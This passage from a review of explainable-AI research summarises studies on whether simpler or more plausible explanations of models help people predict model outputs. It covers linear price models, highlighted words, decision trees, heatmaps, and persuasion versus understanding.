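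The benefit did not extend to participants' own price estimates. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it closely would have helped them. But those who saw two weights followed it no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature black box.

Showing people the model's weights even made one kind of mistake harder to catch. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People also corrected the mistake better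 when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model.

### Three uses for a few highlighted words

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested whether one explanation can serve several purposes. They used nine methods to pick up to three words or phrases that supported a neural network's prediction. The texts were product reviews, judged by 367 online workers, and abstracts of scientific papers, judged by 121 people, mostly graduate students. The participants had three tasks:

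- Choose the better of two classifiers by comparing the words each had relied on.
- Guess the class that a confident classifier had predicted, from the selected words alone.
- Work out the true class when the classifier was unsure, from its prediction and the words for and against it.

A confident answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and an unsure answer scored 0.5 or −0.5. The table gives average scores for reviews, then abstracts.

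| Method | Choosing the better classifier | Guessing the prediction | Resolving an unsure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Phrases from a surrogate tree | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

Relevance propagation traces the network's output back through its layers to the words. The tree imitates the network's last layers, and its explanation consists of the phrases it tested for that text.

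LIME's words were very good for guessing the network's predictions, including wrong ones, but almost useless for the other two tasks. They may have worked for guessing simply because LIME has access to the prediction. A method that picked "excellent" from every review the network classified as positive would let people guess the prediction just as well, whether or not the network had used that word.

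On the first task, people tended to prefer whichever classifier came with more evidence. They took a short explanation for a lack of reasons, which may have hurt the tree. It gave only about two phrases per text, and fewer for the better classifier.

### Where counting parts goes wrong

These results show that a line, a new concept and a weight do not each take the same effort to read. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, compared four common counts: the number of nodes in a tree, the average length of a path, the number of features in the whole tree, and the number on a typical path. They trained hundreds of accurate models per dataset and ranked them by each count. The best model by one count could rank far down by another, so a designer who minimises the wrong count may reject the model that people would find easiest.

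They then had an algorithm show a decision tree to a small group of machine learning researchers, time how long the group took to work out its predictions, and use the times to choose the next tree. After ten rounds with nine researchers and data on mushrooms, the algorithm had chosen a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths. With seven researchers and census data, it chose one with the fewest features. The groups were too small to show statistically significant differences. Still, the simulations suggest that timing people on a few examples can be a better way to choose a tree than exactly counting the wrong property.

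Size can mislead even more when people learn about a system by watching it. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Without a description of the algorithm, participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it as they would. Some algorithms built on large language models met these conditions and were predictable, but some that only counted certain terms did not, and participants were close to guessing on those.

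This helps designers who can choose what an algorithm does, but it helps auditors less. Someone who predicts a language model's output by asking "would I call this post political?" is relying on their own judgement. Their predictions will be wrong on the posts where the model's output differs from that judgement, and those are the posts an auditor wants to find.

Whether people prefer shorter explanations is a separate question from whether such explanations help them. *Unpacking Interpretability* reports that 73 people choosing between optimal solutions to a puzzle-like problem tended to prefer the simpler one, but measured differences in complexity explained only about 8% of the variation in their choices. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study in which the largest share of people wanted fewer than 16 concepts in an explanation,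 while accuracy was highest with a maximum of eight.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can be easy to read and still surprise its reader, as with the heatmap that marks patient information in the background of a scan. Plausibility therefore has to be tested separately from readability, and researchers disagree about whether plausibility conflicts with fidelity.

Lu and Ma (2024) conclude in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* that an explanation can be both faithful and plausible. They applied six explanation methods to networks that classify film reviews, spoken commands and newsgroup posts. To measure plausibility, they compared each method's ranking of the words with one by GPT-4, whose rankings had closely matched an NLP researcher's on a sample (correlations of 0.71 to 0.86). Shapley values and LIME did well on both measures.

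The evidence for plausibility is weak, however. For reviews and commands, Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4, but the average text had only seven to nine words. Two random choices of four words from a text that short would overlap by about half. Over the full rankings, all the methods agreed only weakly with GPT-4. The fidelity tests also favored Shapley values and LIME, because the tests replace words and observe the output, much as those two methods do to calculate their scores.

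GPT-4 produced its own rankings from only the text and its label. On newsgroup posts, its choices scored 0.58 for comprehensiveness with one of the networks, compared with 0.22 to 0.27 for two gradient methods that used the network itself. The network had probably learned to use the words a person would expect, so plausible explanations were also faithful. The result is little evidence about a network that has learned something else.

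In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied networks of that kind. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that often indicated the right label: a coloured patch, a matching type of background or a tint over the whole image. They then trained networks with an outline of the garment, which represented the reason a person would approve. Some training methods pushed the network's heatmap towards the garment, and another showed the network the garment with everything else removed.

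Pushing the heatmap toward the garment increased the share of the heatmap on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer predicted the label, it improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while training on the garment alone improved it by up to 4.8. Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity by altering parts of the image in order of their supposed importance, and found that it improved only in some settings.

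In one case, a combination of methods made a network rely less on the coloured patch, and its heatmaps shifted towards the garment. Yet fidelity fell, apparently because the heatmaps changed more than the network's reliance on the patch did. Before the extra training, a heatmap that marked the patch was accurate, though implausible. No people took part in this study, so it shows how training can produce more convincing heatmaps but not how many readers they would convince.

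### Detecting explanations that only persuade

Readers who see an answer with sensible reasons for it can easily feel that they understand the model. In an experiment by Baer and colleagues, 59% of people with perfect heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 40% of those whose heatmaps had 70% overlap and 37% of those with 55%. Yet the latter two groups were barely better than chance at predicting what the AI would do. Ratings tracked performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and mainly among people who predicted well. Researchers therefore can't use a satisfaction survey to detect an explanation that is persuasive but unhelpful.

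The results for unsure predictions in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study are another sign of persuasion. On reviews, LIME's words scored 0.50 when the classifier was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, while random words scored 0.53 and −0.43. Readers mostly went along with the classifier whatever words they saw. Averaging the scores for right and wrong predictions would have hidden this by giving a result close to zero, so researchers should report them separately.

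The effect can also depend on who is reading. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports that people who could already solve a problem did very well with a short summary of a language model's reasoning and rarely accepted a wrong answer. People who were somewhat familiar with the problem but weren't confident of solving it needed more help and were less able to check the summary, and for them it was the most harmful of the explanations tested.

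Several study designs can separate persuasion from understanding. Researchers can hide the model's answer and ask people to predict it, as Baer and colleagues did. To check whether people could do this without help, researchers can test them before and after they see the explanations, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). They can also give some participants a placebo, an explanation that contains no new information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which people choose when to claim a US state pension, with either a placebo or an explanation that reflects the underlying calculator. The researchers measure how far each choice is from the best one.

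In a stricter test, people see the explanation and then predict whether changing the input will change the model's answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation. A reader who relies on "yes when x1 = 1" for the three-input model would often fail this test.

Because such studies are slow, some researchers use models in place of human readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a second model with the same architecture as the target, trained to predict the target's outputs with the explanations as extra input. But a network may find useful patterns in explanations that no person would notice. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can also bypass the explanation. For example, a language model asked to predict how a classifier labeled a film review can judge the review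 itself.

### Which simplifications have helped

The table lists the clearest benefits for readers in these studies.

| Simplification | Readers | Task | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer new concepts in a set of rules | Online workers who passed practice questions | Applying rules on the screen | About 6 seconds saved per concept |
| Grouping details that lead to the same result | Online participants | Classifying new cases from memory | Higher accuracy, in small groups |
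| Grouping details and removing irrelevant ones | Online participants | Classifying new cases from memory | Faster answers |
| Two visible weights instead of eight | Online workers in the US | Guessing a linear model's prediction | Much smaller errors |
| Three words chosen by LIME | Online workers and graduate students | Guessing a text classifier's prediction | Scores of about 0.7, against 0.1 for random words |

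In every row but the last, the shorter version was no less faithful on the cases people saw. Lage and colleagues wrote each set of rules to be the whole system, Saribatur and colleagues cut only details that made no difference, and the two apartment models agreed with each other. These studies support removing what readers don't need, but they don't show that readers gain from a less faithful explanation. A direct test would give some people a short, approximate explanation of a network and others a longer, more accurate explanation of the same network, then compare how well each group predicts its outputs on new inputs.
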